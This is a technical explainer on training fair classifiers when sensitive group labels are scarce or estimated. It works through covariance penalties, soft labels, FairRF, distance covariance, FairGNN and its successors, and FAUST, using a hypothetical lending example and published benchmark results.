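| Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint | 0.948 | 0.947 |
| A similar constraint, only for people with a positive outcome | 0.927 | 0.905 |
| Reductions, which repeatedly reweight the training data | 0.939 | 0.903 |
| Dentcheva and Tian's method | 0.953 | 0.946 |

The flips reduce the covariance to 60% of its true value but don't move the point where it is zero, which probably explains why the covariance constraint still worked so well. The constraint for people with a positive outcome has the same form but uses only about a quarter of the data, so chance errors may affect it more.

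These conditions are favourable because the flips were random and Dentcheva and Tian reported the best settings for each existing method. A lender with 200 known groups could hardly identify those settings.

### Soft labels that give the true covariance

Soft labels can avoid the shrinkage altogether. Let x be all the information the classifier uses about an applicant, and let r(x) = P(s = 1 | x) be the true probability that someone with that information belongs to group 1. Once x is known, ŷ is fixed, so

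E[r(x) ŷ] = E[E[s | x] ŷ] = E[E[sŷ | x]] = E[sŷ]

The average of r(x) is also the same as the average of s. Therefore

Cov(r(x), ŷ) = Cov(s, ŷ)

This proof doesn't use the independent-error assumption. It works for every classifier that uses only x, so the equality still holds as the classifier changes during training. The estimator must use everything the classifier uses, but it may also use extra information, such as a surname.

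A probability can be accurate in a weaker sense and still fail. Suppose the lender replaces each hard label with the share of people with that label who truly belong to group 1, P(s = 1 | ŝ). Applicants labelled 1 get 0.842 and applicants labelled 0 get 0.129. These probabilities are well calibrated, since exactly 84.2% of the people given 0.842 are members. But the covariance is

(0.842 − 0.129) × (−0.0336) = −0.024

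This is only half the true value, and a worse estimate than hard labels give. Everyone with the same hard label gets the same new label, although the classifier still approves 30% of the true members among them and 50% of the others.

Of the 42,000 people the lender approves, 12,000, or 28.6%, belong to group 1, but the average soft label among all those approved is 34.3%, which overstates the group's share. Soft labels give the right covariance only if they are accurate on average among the people the classifier approves as well as among people with the same label.

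*Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (2021) turns this requirement into a training goal. It considers an organisation that knows people's groups and builds an estimator for others who don't. The organisation doesn't know which classifiers the others will train, so the estimator has to work for a whole family of them. An estimator r is multiaccurate for a family if, for every classifier f in it,

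E[r(x) f(x)] = E[s f(x)]

This is easier to achieve than finding the true probability for every individual, because errors only have to cancel out in the averages used to compute the covariance. Logistic regression does this for linear scores. At the minimum of its cross-entropy loss, the errors s − r have an average product of zero with every feature, and so with any weighted sum of features. If a lender fits a logistic regression to its 200 labelled applicants without a penalty on the weights, it will therefore get the exact covariance for any linear score among those 200.

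The equality may not extend to the other 99,800 applicants. About 84 of the 200 labelled applicants would be approved, and group 1's share of those 84 has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The lender could barely distinguish a share of 34.3% from one of 28.6% for a single classifier, and training passes through thousands of classifiers.

Equal opportunity is more demanding because it compares only people who would repay. The soft labels must then be accurate among approved applicants who repay, and accuracy among all approved applicants may not guarantee this. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* therefore requires an estimator meant for many prediction tasks to be accurate on groups defined by outcomes as well as features.

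### Penalising related features

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, don't use an estimator at all. Their method, FairRF, starts from a list of features that someone believes are related to the sensitive attribute. For sex in Adult, they chose age, marital status and family relationship. The classifier still uses these features, but FairRF penalises their covariance with its predictions:

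L_C + η Σ wⱼ |Cov(xⱼ, ŷ)| + γ Σ wⱼ²

The weights wⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1. Training alternates between updating the classifier with the weights fixed and updating the weights with the classifier fixed. The last term stops all the weight from going to one feature.

The weights minimise the total penalty, so they are larger for features that covary less with the predictions. If two features have covariances of 0.1 and 0.3, and γ = 0.5, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. This protects accuracy by giving less weight to the features that the classifier relies on most. But if one of those features is also the main source of unfairness, the method will underweight it.

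A theorem supports the approach but gives only a weak guarantee. The theorem is stated in terms of correlation, which is covariance divided by both standard deviations and lies between −1 and 1. If a feature has a correlation of ρ with the group and none with the predictions, then the correlation between group and predictions is at most √(1 − ρ²) in absolute value. For ρ = 0.9, this limit is 0.44. The lender's decisions have a correlation of only 0.20 with the group before any fairness method is applied, so a feature would need a correlation of at least 0.98 with the group to guarantee any improvement.

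The experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. The sensitive attribute was sex in LSAC, a dataset of law school admissions, and race in COMPAS. The table gives percentages and percentage points.

| Training | Adult: accuracy | Adult: gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: gap | LSAC: accuracy | LSAC: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 85.6 | 8.9 | 68.1 | 17.1 | 80.5 | 1.6 |
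| Related features removed | 80.1 | 7.1 | 59.5 | 18.5 | 76.3 | 1.5 |
| FairRF | 83.2 | 6.6 | 66.1 | 14.3 | 79.6 | 0.7 |
| Covariance penalty with true groups | 84.5 | 5.8 | 67.4 | 12.2 | 80.1 | 0.4 |

FairRF was more accurate and had smaller gaps than a model trained without the related features, and it achieved more than half of the gap reduction possible with true groups. However, Zhao and colleagues define the gap as a difference in mean predicted probabilities, which is what the penalty targets, so the results don't show how much the gap in yes/no decisions changed.

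Another result raises doubts about the role of the chosen features. When Zhao and colleagues picked features at random, the parity gap on Adult fell to 5.7 points, lower than with the chosen features. Some of the random features may have been related to sex. The penalty may also have narrowed the whole range of predictions, which brings the group means closer whichever features it targets. The chosen features did better on equal opportunity, with a gap of 2.5 points compared with 4.1 for the random ones. They also did better on COMPAS, where random features reduced the parity gap only to 16.1 points and lowered accuracy more.

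FairRF suits a lender that has no group labels but knows its market well. With 200 labels, the lender can at least check its list of related features by estimating each feature's correlation with the group to within about 0.07.

### Measures that detect any dependence

Ordinary covariance compares only averages, a limitation that distance covariance addresses by measuring whether pairs of people who differ more in one quantity also tend to differ more in the other. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) explains that distance covariance is zero only if the two quantities are independent. If scores are independent of group, approval rates are equal across groups at every cut-off.

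For two groups, the squared distance covariance works out as

2p²(1 − p)² (2A − B − C)

A is the average difference in score between a member of group 1 and a member of group 0. B is the average difference between two members of group 1, and C is the average difference between two members of group 0. In the earlier example, where group 0 scored 0.9 or 0.1 and group 1 always scored 0.5, A is 0.4, B is 0 and C is 0.4. With the lender's group sizes, the result is 0.046, so this measure detects a difference that ordinary covariance misses.

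Wrong labels still shrink the squared distance covariance. Under the independent-error assumption, the lender's hard labels multiply it by 0.7², or 0.49. With soft labels, using the difference between two people's probabilities gives the wrong answer. Two applicants who each have a 50% chance of belonging to group 1 have identical soft labels, yet there is a 50% chance that they belong to different groups. If the lender instead uses the probability that two applicants belong to different groups, the soft-label proof also applies to pairs, and accurate probabilities again give the true value.

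The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which *FairSplit* uses, also compares pairs but replaces distances with kernels, functions that measure how similar two people are. With linear kernels, HSIC is squared covariance, as *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) notes, so it can also miss nonlinear dependence. With suitable nonlinear kernels, it is zero only when the variables are independent.

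*FairSplit* bounds the difference in mean scores by a constant times the square root of HSIC. The constant depends on the sizes of the two smallest groups. It is 2.9 for groups of 40% and 60%, but 21.6 for three groups of 85%, 10% and 5%. The same remaining dependence could therefore allow a difference about seven times as large in the second case.

These measures take more computation because they compare every pair of applicants. A batch of 512 applicants has about 131,000 pairs, and all 100,000 applicants have about 5 billion. Small batches also show dependence that arises by chance. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) uses a corrected estimate of distance covariance that averages zero when there is no dependence.

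Distance covariance can also handle several sensitive attributes at once, but combining them can hide a disparity in one. Song and Palanisamy (2024), in *MAPPING*, trained graph neural networks on artificial data with two sensitive attributes, where the bias was either only in people's features or only in the links between them. The distance correlation (a rescaled distance covariance) between the predictions and both attributes together was 26.8% with biased features and 17.0% with biased links. The network trained on biased links was fairer by this measure, but its parity gap for the more important attribute was 35.9 points, compared with 15.4 for the other network.

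## Using both objectives together: FairGNN

FairGNN trains an estimator, a classifier and an adversary on data about people linked in a network, and adds a covariance penalty on the classifier's predictions. Dai and Wang published it in 2021, and researchers still use it as a baseline for graph methods that work when few people's sensitive attributes are known.

### The full objective

Let β be the weight of the covariance penalty and λ the weight of the adversarial term. The objective is

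min over the classifier and estimator, max over the adversary: L_C + L_E + β |Cov(ŝ, ŷ)| + λ L_A

The prediction loss L_C covers only people whose outcome is known, and the estimator's loss L_E covers only people whose group is known. The two fairness terms cover everyone in the network.

The paper's formula subtracts the adversarial term. But the paper first defines L_A as a score that rises when the adversary guesses better, so subtracting it would train the adversary to fail and the classifier to reveal the group. The minus sign works only if L_A is redefined as the adversary's loss. The formula above keeps the first definition, so it has a plus sign.

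In the paper's objective, α weights the covariance penalty and β weights the adversarial term, but the discussion of tuning reverses them. Anyone copying the recommended values needs to check which term each one refers to.

In theory, the covariance penalty adds nothing once the adversarial term reaches its minimum. If h has the same distribution in both pseudo-groups, so do the predictions, and the covariance between predictions and pseudo-labels is zero. Dai and Wang add the penalty because adversarial training may not reach that minimum. They also prove that, under the independent-error assumption, predictions that are independent of the true group have zero covariance with the pseudo-labels, so the penalty doesn't conflict with the goal of independence.

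In practice, the covariance penalty also equalises the groups' average predicted probabilities, which the adversary alone may not do. FairGNN's adversary is linear, so it can only equalise the average h. The classifier then passes a weighted sum of h through a sigmoid curve to get a probability, so two groups with the same average h can still have different average probabilities.

Even together, the two terms don't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose h is a single number and the lender approves everyone with h above zero. In group 0, half the applicants have h = 1 and half have h = −1. In group 1, 51.6% have h = 1, 40.9% have h = −2 and 7.5% have h = 4. Both groups have an average h of about 0 and an average probability of about 0.5, but the lender approves 59% of group 1 and 50% of group 0.

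### The training loop

Training has four steps:

1. Train the estimator alone on the people whose group is known, so that its guesses carry some information before anything else depends on them.
2. Use it to guess the group of everyone else, and keep the true labels for the people who have them.
3. Update the classifier and the estimator to lower the full objective, and the adversary to raise L_A.
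4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the training converges.

L_A uses soft labels, so someone with a 0.7 probability of belonging to group 1 contributes 0.7 log a(h) + 0.3 log(1 − a(h)). The adversary therefore gains little from a confident prediction about a person whose group is unclear.

FairGNN uses small networks, and its estimator is a graph convolutional network (GCN) with one hidden layer of 128 units. A GCN is a GNN that combines neighbours' features by a fixed rule. The classifier can be another GCN or a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each link. Dai and Wang call the two versions FairGCN and FairGAT. FairGCN uses a covariance weight of 100 and an adversary weight of 1, while FairGAT uses 2 and 0.1.

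These weights are easier to compare by how much they add to the objective for the same difference between groups. In the loan example, a difference of one percentage point between the groups' mean predictions is a covariance of 0.0024. At FairGCN's weight of 100, even this small difference adds 0.24 to the objective, which is large relative to the prediction loss of 0.69 for a classifier that gives everyone a probability of 0.5. At a weight of 2, it adds only 0.005.

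### Results

Dai and Wang tested FairGNN on the two Pokec datasets and the NBA dataset. On each Pokec dataset, training used 200 known group labels and 500 known outcomes. On the NBA dataset, which covers 403 players, training used 50 known group labels and 100 known outcomes. The NBA task was to predict whether a player's salary was above the median. The table gives averages over five runs, in percentages and percentage points.

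| Model | Pokec-z: accuracy | Pokec-z: parity gap | Pokec-n: accuracy | Pokec-n: parity gap | NBA: accuracy | NBA: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70.2 | 9.9 | 70.5 | 9.6 | 71.2 | 7.9 |
| FairGCN | 70.0 | 0.9 | 70.1 | 0.8 | 71.1 | 1.0 |
| GAT | 70.4 | 9.1 | 70.3 | 9.4 | 71.9 | 10.2 |
| FairGAT | 70.1 | 0.5 | 70.0 | 0.6 | 71.5 | 0.7 |

FairGNN removed at least 87% of the parity gap in every case and lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. The equal opportunity gap also fell, for example from 9.1 to 1.7 points with the GCN on Pokec-z, although neither fairness term targets it.

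FairGCN was almost 5 points more accurate than older methods on Pokec-z, mainly because it used the links between people. Edwards and Storkey's adversarial method was 65.4% accurate with a gap of 2.8 points, and Zhang and colleagues' was 65.2% accurate with a gap of 1.9. Neither used the links, and an ordinary neural network without them was about as accurate, at 65.3%. Dai and Wang also gave the two older methods a summary of each person's position in the social network, which raised accuracy to 68.0% and 67.5% but widened the gaps to 5.8 and 4.7 points. These methods also had no pseudo-labels, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of pseudo-labels from that of the rest of FairGCN's design.

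The NBA results are weak evidence because the test set has only about 200 players, including about 53 from the smaller group. If a classifier predicted a high salary for half of each group, the measured gap would have a standard error of 8 points, so a perfectly fair classifier would show an average gap of about 6 points by chance. That is not far below the ordinary GCN's 7.9. FairGCN's average of 1.0 is surprisingly small for a test set of this size. The covariance penalty may partly explain this result, since the penalty covers every player in the network, including those in the test set. The choice of settings may also have contributed.

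This overlap between training and testing matters for the Pokec results too. FairGNN trains on the test users' profiles, links and pseudo-labels, though not on their true groups or outcomes. A lender would also want to know whether the classifier treats next month's applicants fairly, which these experiments don't test.

The sensitive attributes, region and nationality, are also fairly easy cases, with only two groups each. Dai and Wang left handling more than two groups, or several attributes at once, for future work. Region is unusually easy to infer from friendships because most friends live in the same region. Race or religion might be harder to infer, and the errors might follow a different pattern.

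### What each part contributes

To find out which parts matter, Dai and Wang removed them one at a time on Pokec-z and tuned the weights again for each version:

- Without the estimator, the fairness terms used only the 200 known groups, and the parity gap was much larger than with the full system.
- Without the adversary, the gap was much smaller than with an ordinary GNN but much larger than with the full system.
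- Without the covariance penalty, the result was similar. The gap lay well below that of an ordinary GNN and well above that of the full system.

The two penalties therefore seem to complement each other, at least on this dataset. Dai and Wang's explanation is that one acts on the representation and the other on the prediction. The linear adversary may also matter, because a stronger one might leave less for the covariance penalty to do, but they didn't test this.

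Having an estimator mattered more than how good it was, since the classifier was only slightly less fair with the weaker estimator, which used only profile data. This agrees with the theory that noisy labels can be enough to enforce fairness if their errors are unrelated to how the classifier treats people.

Adding more group labels barely changed FairGAT's fairness gap but slightly raised its accuracy. The version without an estimator needed many more group labels to become fair, and it lost a little accuracy as they increased. This is probably because extra group labels only make FairGAT's pseudo-labels more accurate, whereas without an estimator they extend the fairness terms to more people. FairGAT also stayed fair when the number of known outcomes rose from 500 to 2,000.

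### An estimator that can change its guesses

The objective is flawed because its fairness terms can fall without any change in the classifier's predictions. Step 3 trains both the estimator and the classifier to lower the full objective, and the fairness terms depend on the estimator's pseudo-labels, so training can reduce these terms by changing the pseudo-labels alone.

In the loan example, the estimator assigns 38,000 applicants to pseudo-group 1, and the lender approves 12,600 of them. Suppose the estimator moved 3,360 approved applicants into pseudo-group 1 and 3,360 rejected ones out of it. The group would still have 38,000 members, but it would now include 15,960 approved applicants, or 42%, the same as the lender's overall approval rate. The covariance would rise from −0.0336 to zero. No applicant's decision would change, so the true gap would still be 20 points.

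L_E is supposed to keep the guesses accurate, but it covers only 200 people and has a weight of 1. At FairGCN's covariance weight of 100, removing a covariance of 0.0336 lowers the objective by 3.36. An estimator that gave everyone the same probability of 0.4 would bring the covariance to zero, and its L_E would be only 0.67. Its labels would then carry no information, which violates a condition of Dai and Wang's theorem. The classifier can also lower the penalty by becoming fairer, but nothing in the objective ensures that most of the reduction comes from this.

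Soft labels make this possible because they change smoothly with the estimator's parameters, so the fairness terms can act on these labels directly. A hard label jumps from 0 to 1 at a cut-off, so it doesn't give the training program a direction in which to adjust the estimator.

There is no sign that this problem ruined the published results. Dai and Wang measured the gaps with true groups, and the true gap on Pokec-z would probably not have fallen to 0.9 points if the estimator's labels had become useless. It is unclear from the instructions published with the code whether the fairness terms can change the estimator, so a lender that reuses the code should check this before training.

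Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the same risk in *Fair Graph Learning with Limited Sensitive Attribute Information*. In their example, a model makes the groups look more equal by relabeling a man with a positive outcome as a woman. To avoid this, their system, FGLISA, first trains the model that infers groups, then treats the inferred groups as fixed numbers so the fairness loss can't alter them. Their experiments don't include a version without this protection, so they don't show how much harm joint training does in practice.

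### Known groups used for selection

The figure of 200 known groups understates how much group information the Pokec experiments used. Dai and Wang's paper describes choosing the weights by cross-validation on the training set. The instructions that Dai and Wang published with their code add another choice, the epoch (one round of training) from which to take the final model. For FairGCN on Pokec-z, the program runs for 2,000 epochs and applies two rules:

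- Consider only epochs with a validation accuracy above 69% and a validation AUC above 76%.
- Among these, choose the epoch with the smallest sum of the parity gap and the equal opportunity gap.

The second rule requires knowing the true group of everyone in the validation set. That set contains 25% of the people whose group and outcome are both on record, and it doesn't overlap with the 200. In the NBA dataset it has about 100 players, twice as many as the 50 whose groups the estimator learned from.

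A lender that knows the group of only 200 people can't copy this procedure. If it held back 50 of them to measure the parity gap, the standard error would be about 14 points, and chance would mostly determine which epoch had the smallest gap. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 9,400 people whose group is known. FairGNN's results therefore show what the method can do when someone with far more labels chooses the stopping point.

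The instructions also warn that a different version of the graph software "can affect the results a lot".

### Later systems

Later systems change how the pseudo-labels arise and how they enter the fairness terms.

*Towards Fair Graph Neural Networks via Graph Counterfactual without Sensitive Attributes* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses no known groups. Its system, Fairwos, trains an encoder to predict the outcome and treats each number in the encoder's output as a pseudo-attribute. It then approximates a counterfactual, meaning what a person's data would look like if the attribute were different. Changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone can produce unrealistic people, so for each person Fairwos finds the most similar real people with the same outcome but a different value of the pseudo-attribute. It trains the classifier to give them all similar representations.

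With a GCN on Pokec-z, Fairwos reduced the parity gap from 8.1 to 5.0 points and raised accuracy from 69.7% to 70.6%. The remaining gap is much larger than FairGNN's 0.9 points, although Fairwos had no group labels, and the paper doesn't test the two side by side. According to the paper's text, the pseudo-attributes that affect the representation most should get more weight, but its formula gives them less.

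Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *fairGNN-WOD*, also start without known groups. A first model infers a hidden variable from people's features and links, with a penalty that keeps it unrelated to the outcome. This model is then frozen. A second model splits each person's representation into parts, finds those that predict the inferred group and masks the group information in them. Removing the second model's covariance penalty made the classifier much less fair with little effect on accuracy. On Pokec-z the parity gap was 2.8 points, compared with 7.5 for an ordinary GCN. The paper doesn't include a comparison with FairGNN either. With no known groups, nothing ensures that the hidden variable corresponds to region rather than to some other difference between users.

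FairGLite, introduced in *Fairness-Aware Graph Representation Learning with Limited Demographic Information* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), trains an estimator on people whose group is known, freezes it, and gives people with confident pseudo-labels more influence on the fairness terms. It directly penalises differences between the groups' distributions of representations instead of using an adversary, and adds a squared covariance penalty on each component of the representation. Its tests hid the group of only 40% of people in the training and validation data. On Pokec-z, that would leave about 20,000 people with known groups for training, roughly 100 times as many as in Dai and Wang's experiments.

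FGLISA splits what it learns about each person into a part related to the sensitive attribute and a part unrelated to it. It infers missing group labels from the related part only, to keep other characteristics, such as race when the attribute is sex, from distorting the guesses.

The FairGLite and FGLISA papers both test FairGNN. Credit is a dataset of 30,000 credit card holders linked by similar spending and payment patterns, with age as the sensitive attribute. The table gives percentages and percentage points.

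| Test | GCN: accuracy | GCN: gap | FairGNN: accuracy | FairGNN: gap | New system: accuracy | New system: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGLite, Pokec-z | 69.9 | 7.5 | 68.9 | 3.8 | 67.1 | 3.1 |
| FairGLite, Pokec-n | 68.9 | 8.4 | 67.5 | 3.6 | 68.9 | 2.3 |
| FairGLite, NBA | 66.8 | 6.3 | 65.8 | 3.6 | 72.3 | 3.2 |
| FairGLite, Credit | 78.1 | 11.7 | 68.7 | 12.3 | 74.3 | 3.5 |
| FGLISA, Pokec-z | 69.9 | 7.5 | 68.9 | 5.8 | 69.5 | 2.7 |
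| FGLISA, Pokec-n | 68.9 | 8.4 | 72.6 | 3.6 | 67.3 | 1.6 |
| FGLISA, Credit | 78.1 | 11.7 | 68.7 | 12.3 | 75.8 | 5.8 |

FairGLite and FGLISA both had smaller gaps than FairGNN in every test, but some of the differences are small. On Pokec-z, FairGLite's gap was 0.7 points smaller, which is well within the variation between runs, and FairGLite was less accurate than FairGNN. On Pokec-n, FGLISA was 5.3 points less accurate than FairGNN.

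FairGNN did much worse here than in Dai and Wang's experiments. On Pokec-z it removed 91% of the ordinary GCN's gap in the original tests, 49% in the FairGLite tests and 23% in the FGLISA tests. Different weights, data splits or stopping rules might explain the FairGLite result, but a shortage of known groups can't. Even the ordinary GCN's gap varies widely between papers. On Pokec-n it was 9.6 points in Dai and Wang's tests, 8.4 in these tests and 1.4 in the Fairwos tests, which used a version with fewer links and more features. *Disparity, Inequality, and Accuracy Tradeoffs in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (2023) warns that fair graph methods are hard to compare because they use different frameworks and may optimise different measures.

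The Credit result is the most worrying for a lender because this dataset is closest to the loan example. On Credit, FairGNN lost more than 9 points of accuracy, and its gap was slightly larger than the ordinary GCN's. Age may be harder to infer from links based on spending than region is from friendships, which would make the pseudo-labels worse. Badly chosen weights could also explain the result, so the settings for Pokec may not work on a lender's own data.

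### Choosing the two weights

Dai and Wang's settings are a poor guide to choosing the two weights. For FairGAT on Pokec-z, they recommend a covariance weight of 5 to 20 and an adversary weight of 0.001 to 0.01, but their main results used 2 and 0.1. FairGCN's weights of 100 and 1 were the highest values they searched, so larger ones might have worked better.

The way the weights behave is more useful. As Dai and Wang raised the covariance weight, the parity gap fell steadily. As they raised the adversary weight, the gap first fell and then rose again, probably because a very strong adversary makes the classifier hard to train. Accuracy dropped quickly when either weight became too large. It therefore makes sense to start with the covariance penalty:

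1. Train an ordinary classifier five times with different random starting points. This gives a baseline for accuracy and the proxy gap, and shows how much both vary by chance.
2. Train the estimator and freeze it.
3. Leave out the adversary and try covariance weights of 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. If one group is very small, use larger weights, because its size shrinks the covariance.
4. Keep the largest weight that doesn't noticeably reduce accuracy, and add the adversary with weights of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1.
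5. Repeat the most promising combinations with several starting points. If the adversary's benefit is no larger than the variation between runs, leave it out.

The most useful plot has accuracy on one axis and the estimated true gap on the other, with one point per run. If the independent-error assumption is plausible, the lender can estimate the true gap by dividing the proxy gap by q₁ − q₀. Good settings lie just before the point where reducing the gap further starts to lower accuracy much more. A second plot should show accuracy, the covariance and L_A during training. If the estimator isn't frozen, it should also show the share of pseudo-labels that have changed since the estimator's initial training. If the covariance falls while many labels change and approvals stay the same, this suggests that the estimator is lowering the covariance by changing the labels.

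The lender should set its rule for stopping a run before it sees the results. On Pokec-z, Dai and Wang required a minimum accuracy and AUC each about 1.2 points below those of an ordinary GCN, which is a reasonable starting point. Among the epochs that meet such minimums, the lender can choose the one with the smallest proxy gap, averaged over several neighbouring epochs so that the choice doesn't depend on one lucky value. It should apply the same rule to the ordinary classifier, because the rule can change the measured fairness. *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) found that this happened often in knowledge graphs, which link people, places and other things by facts about them.

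The search over weights can stop when raising the weight no longer reduces the gap by more than the variation between runs, or when accuracy falls below the minimum. In FairGLite's tests, fairness levelled off or became slightly worse once the fairness weight passed a certain point, which was much higher on the Pokec datasets than on Credit and NBA.

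## When the estimator's errors are not random

Adversarial training on pseudo-labels guarantees parity between the true groups only under the independent-error assumption. Dai and Wang defend this assumption on the grounds that FairGNN's estimator and classifier share no parameters, but that defence fails if both networks rely on the same information.

Suppose most of a group 0 member's friends belong to group 1. The estimator combines this person's features with those of the friends, so it will probably label the person as group 1. The classifier combines the same features, so its representation of this person will also resemble those of group 1 members. The wrong label and the unusual representation have the same cause, even if the estimator and classifier have separate parameters.

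### A proxy gap of zero

Suppose the lender trains its classifier against the pseudo-labels and then approves 40,000 applicants, as in the table. These figures are hypothetical.

| True group | Pseudo-label | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 32,000 | 10,400 | 32.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 6,000 | 4,800 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 25.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 54,000 | 22,800 | 42.2% |

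The lender approves 15,200 of the 38,000 applicants in pseudo-group 1 and 24,800 of the 62,000 in pseudo-group 0, a rate of 40% in both. In the true groups, it approves 12,400 of 40,000 (31%) and 27,600 of 60,000 (46%). Training has reduced the proxy gap from 14.3 points to zero, but the true gap only from 20 points to 15. The covariance penalty is also zero, and an adversary that received only the decisions could predict the pseudo-group no better than chance.

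The 6,000 mislabelled members of group 0 are the main reason. Perhaps the estimator relied mostly on postcode, and these people live in districts where group 1 is common but have the long credit histories typical of group 0. The fairness terms reward approving more people from pseudo-group 1, regardless of their true group, while the prediction loss favours approving those most likely to repay. If the mislabelled people are the most likely to repay, the classifier can close much of the proxy gap by approving them. Fairness training can therefore break the independent-error assumption even if it held beforehand.

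The covariance shows how the errors hide the true gap. For any classifier,

Cov(ŝ, ŷ) = 0.7 Cov(s, ŷ) + E[Cov(ŝ, ŷ | s)]

The last term is the average covariance between pseudo-label and approval within the true groups. Under the independent-error assumption it is zero. Here it is not:

- True groups: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 × (0.31 − 0.46) = −0.0252
- Within group 1: 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.325 − 0.25) = 0.012
- Within group 0: 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.80 − 0.422) = 0.034
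- Average within the groups: 0.4 × 0.012 + 0.6 × 0.034 = 0.0252

The two parts cancel exactly. The errors could also have the opposite effect. If, within each group, the lender approved people labelled 1 less often than people labelled 0, the last term would be negative. The total would then reach zero only if the lender overcorrected by approving group 1 more often than group 0.

A lender that knows the group of 200 people could hardly detect either problem. It would have to compare approval rates for correctly and incorrectly labelled people of the same group, using people who were not in the estimator's training data. If it held back 50 of them, about 30 would belong to group 0, and the estimator would mislabel about three of those 30.

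### Why a better estimator may not be enough

The assumption can fail even with the best possible estimator. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) prove that predictions can be independent of each person's most likely group and still depend on the true group. They call the result folklore but could not find a precise reference for it.

The proof uses a counterexample with two equally large groups and a single feature x, which is also the outcome to predict. x is uniformly distributed within each range in the table.

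| Range of x | Share of group 1 | Share of group 0 | More likely group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 80% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 20% | 40% | 0 |

Assigning each person to the more likely group is correct for 90% of people, and no estimator that uses only x can do better. The most accurate way to equalise the two pseudo-groups is to add 0.3 to x in pseudo-group 1 and subtract 0.2 in pseudo-group 0, which spreads predictions evenly between 0.3 and 0.8 in both. A lender that approved everyone above 0.55 would then approve 60% of the true group 1 and 40% of the true group 0, a true gap of 20 points, although the proxy gap would be zero.

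The estimator misclassifies only the members of group 1 with x above 0.75, who all get high predictions. More training data would not correct these errors, because the features don't contain the missing information. The exact group probabilities would have revealed the problem, because their covariance with the predictions equals the true covariance.

The proposition also covers models that take the group as an input. In a second counterexample, a model that receives the true groups gives half of each group a prediction above 0.625. When it receives the most likely group instead, the shares are 25% in one group and 50% in the other.

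Generali Lince and colleagues then simulated data in which they could vary how much one feature revealed about the group. When the feature was moderately revealing, using the most likely group in place of the true one left large differences between the true groups. The results matched those obtained with the true groups only when the feature almost completely revealed the group.

### Using probabilities without assigning groups

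Generali Lince and colleagues propose an alternative called FAUST, which adjusts a finished model's predictions without assigning anyone to a group. It gives each person a weight based on their probability of belonging to each group:

Δ(x) = P(s = 1 | x) / P(s = 1) − P(s = 0 | x) / P(s = 0)

In the loan example, an applicant with a 60% chance of belonging to group 1 has a weight Δ of 0.6/0.4 − 0.4/0.6 = 0.83. The weight is 2.08 for a 90% chance and zero for a 40% chance, which is the average. Suppose Δ is averaged over all applicants, with those whose predictions fall outside a given range counted as zero. If the probabilities are accurate, this average equals the difference between the shares of each true group whose predictions fall in that range. FAUST can therefore compare whole distributions of predictions, not only their averages as a covariance does.

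To equalise the distributions, FAUST matches people with positive weights to people with negative weights and moves their predictions together. The person whose weight is larger in absolute value moves further. Suppose one applicant has a 90% chance of belonging to group 1 and a prediction of 0.4, and FAUST matches them with another who has a 10% chance and a prediction of 0.7. At full parity, both predictions would become 0.59.

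The models in these experiments predicted numbers rather than yes/no outcomes: age in the Adult data, first-year grades at US law schools, and violent crime rates in US communities. The sensitive attributes were sex, race (white or non-white) and the community's majority race. The table gives the percentage of the ordinary model's unfairness that remained under each method, with unfairness measured as the largest parity gap at any cut-off. The first two methods use corrections designed for known groups. One applies the correction for the most likely group, and the other averages both groups' corrections, weighted by the probability of each group.

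| Dataset | Most likely group | Averaged corrections | FAUST | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 88 | 88 | 17 | 10 |
| Law school | 44 | 56 | 14 | 13 |
| Communities | 27 | 36 | 18 | 17 |

Averaging the corrections was no better than using the most likely group, so whether soft labels help depends on how the method uses them. FAUST came close to the results with true groups, but it raised the squared error by 5% to 6% on the first two datasets and by 90% on the third, where using the true groups raised it by 64%.

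These results come from estimators that learned from the true groups of everyone in the training data. FAUST still reduced unfairness with only 100 training examples, but adding noise to the group probabilities made it under-correct. It also has trouble when the features reveal almost nothing about the group. In the simulation, it gave nearly everyone the same prediction in this case, sacrificing accuracy to close a gap that was already small.

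### Labels missing in a pattern

The estimator's errors can also depend on whose groups are known. Dai and Wang selected these people at random, but in practice missing answers often follow a pattern. Lina and Silva (2023) note in *Fair Graph Machine Learning Under Adversarial Missingness Processes* that gaps in census and health survey data are related to sex, age and race.

One example is a small network of credit applicants, some of whom have not reported their gender. Among those who have reported it, the parity gap is 25 points. Filling in each missing gender with that of most of the person's neighbours reduces the gap to 9 points, while a different set of guesses raises it to 47. If the second set is correct but the lender trains on the first, the fairness terms have little apparent bias to remove, and the classifier remains biased.

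If the lender favours group 0, the errors that hide the most of the gap are labelling approved members of group 0 as group 1 and labelling rejected members of group 1 as group 0. Of the 14,000 errors in the hypothetical outcome with a proxy gap of zero, 4,800 are of the first kind and 6,000 are of the second.

Someone who wanted a system to look fair could cause such errors by withholding selected group labels. Lina and Silva point out that this is harder to detect than altering records, because missing entries look like ordinary failures in data collection. They prove that choosing the best labels to withhold is NP-hard even in a simplified version of the problem, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

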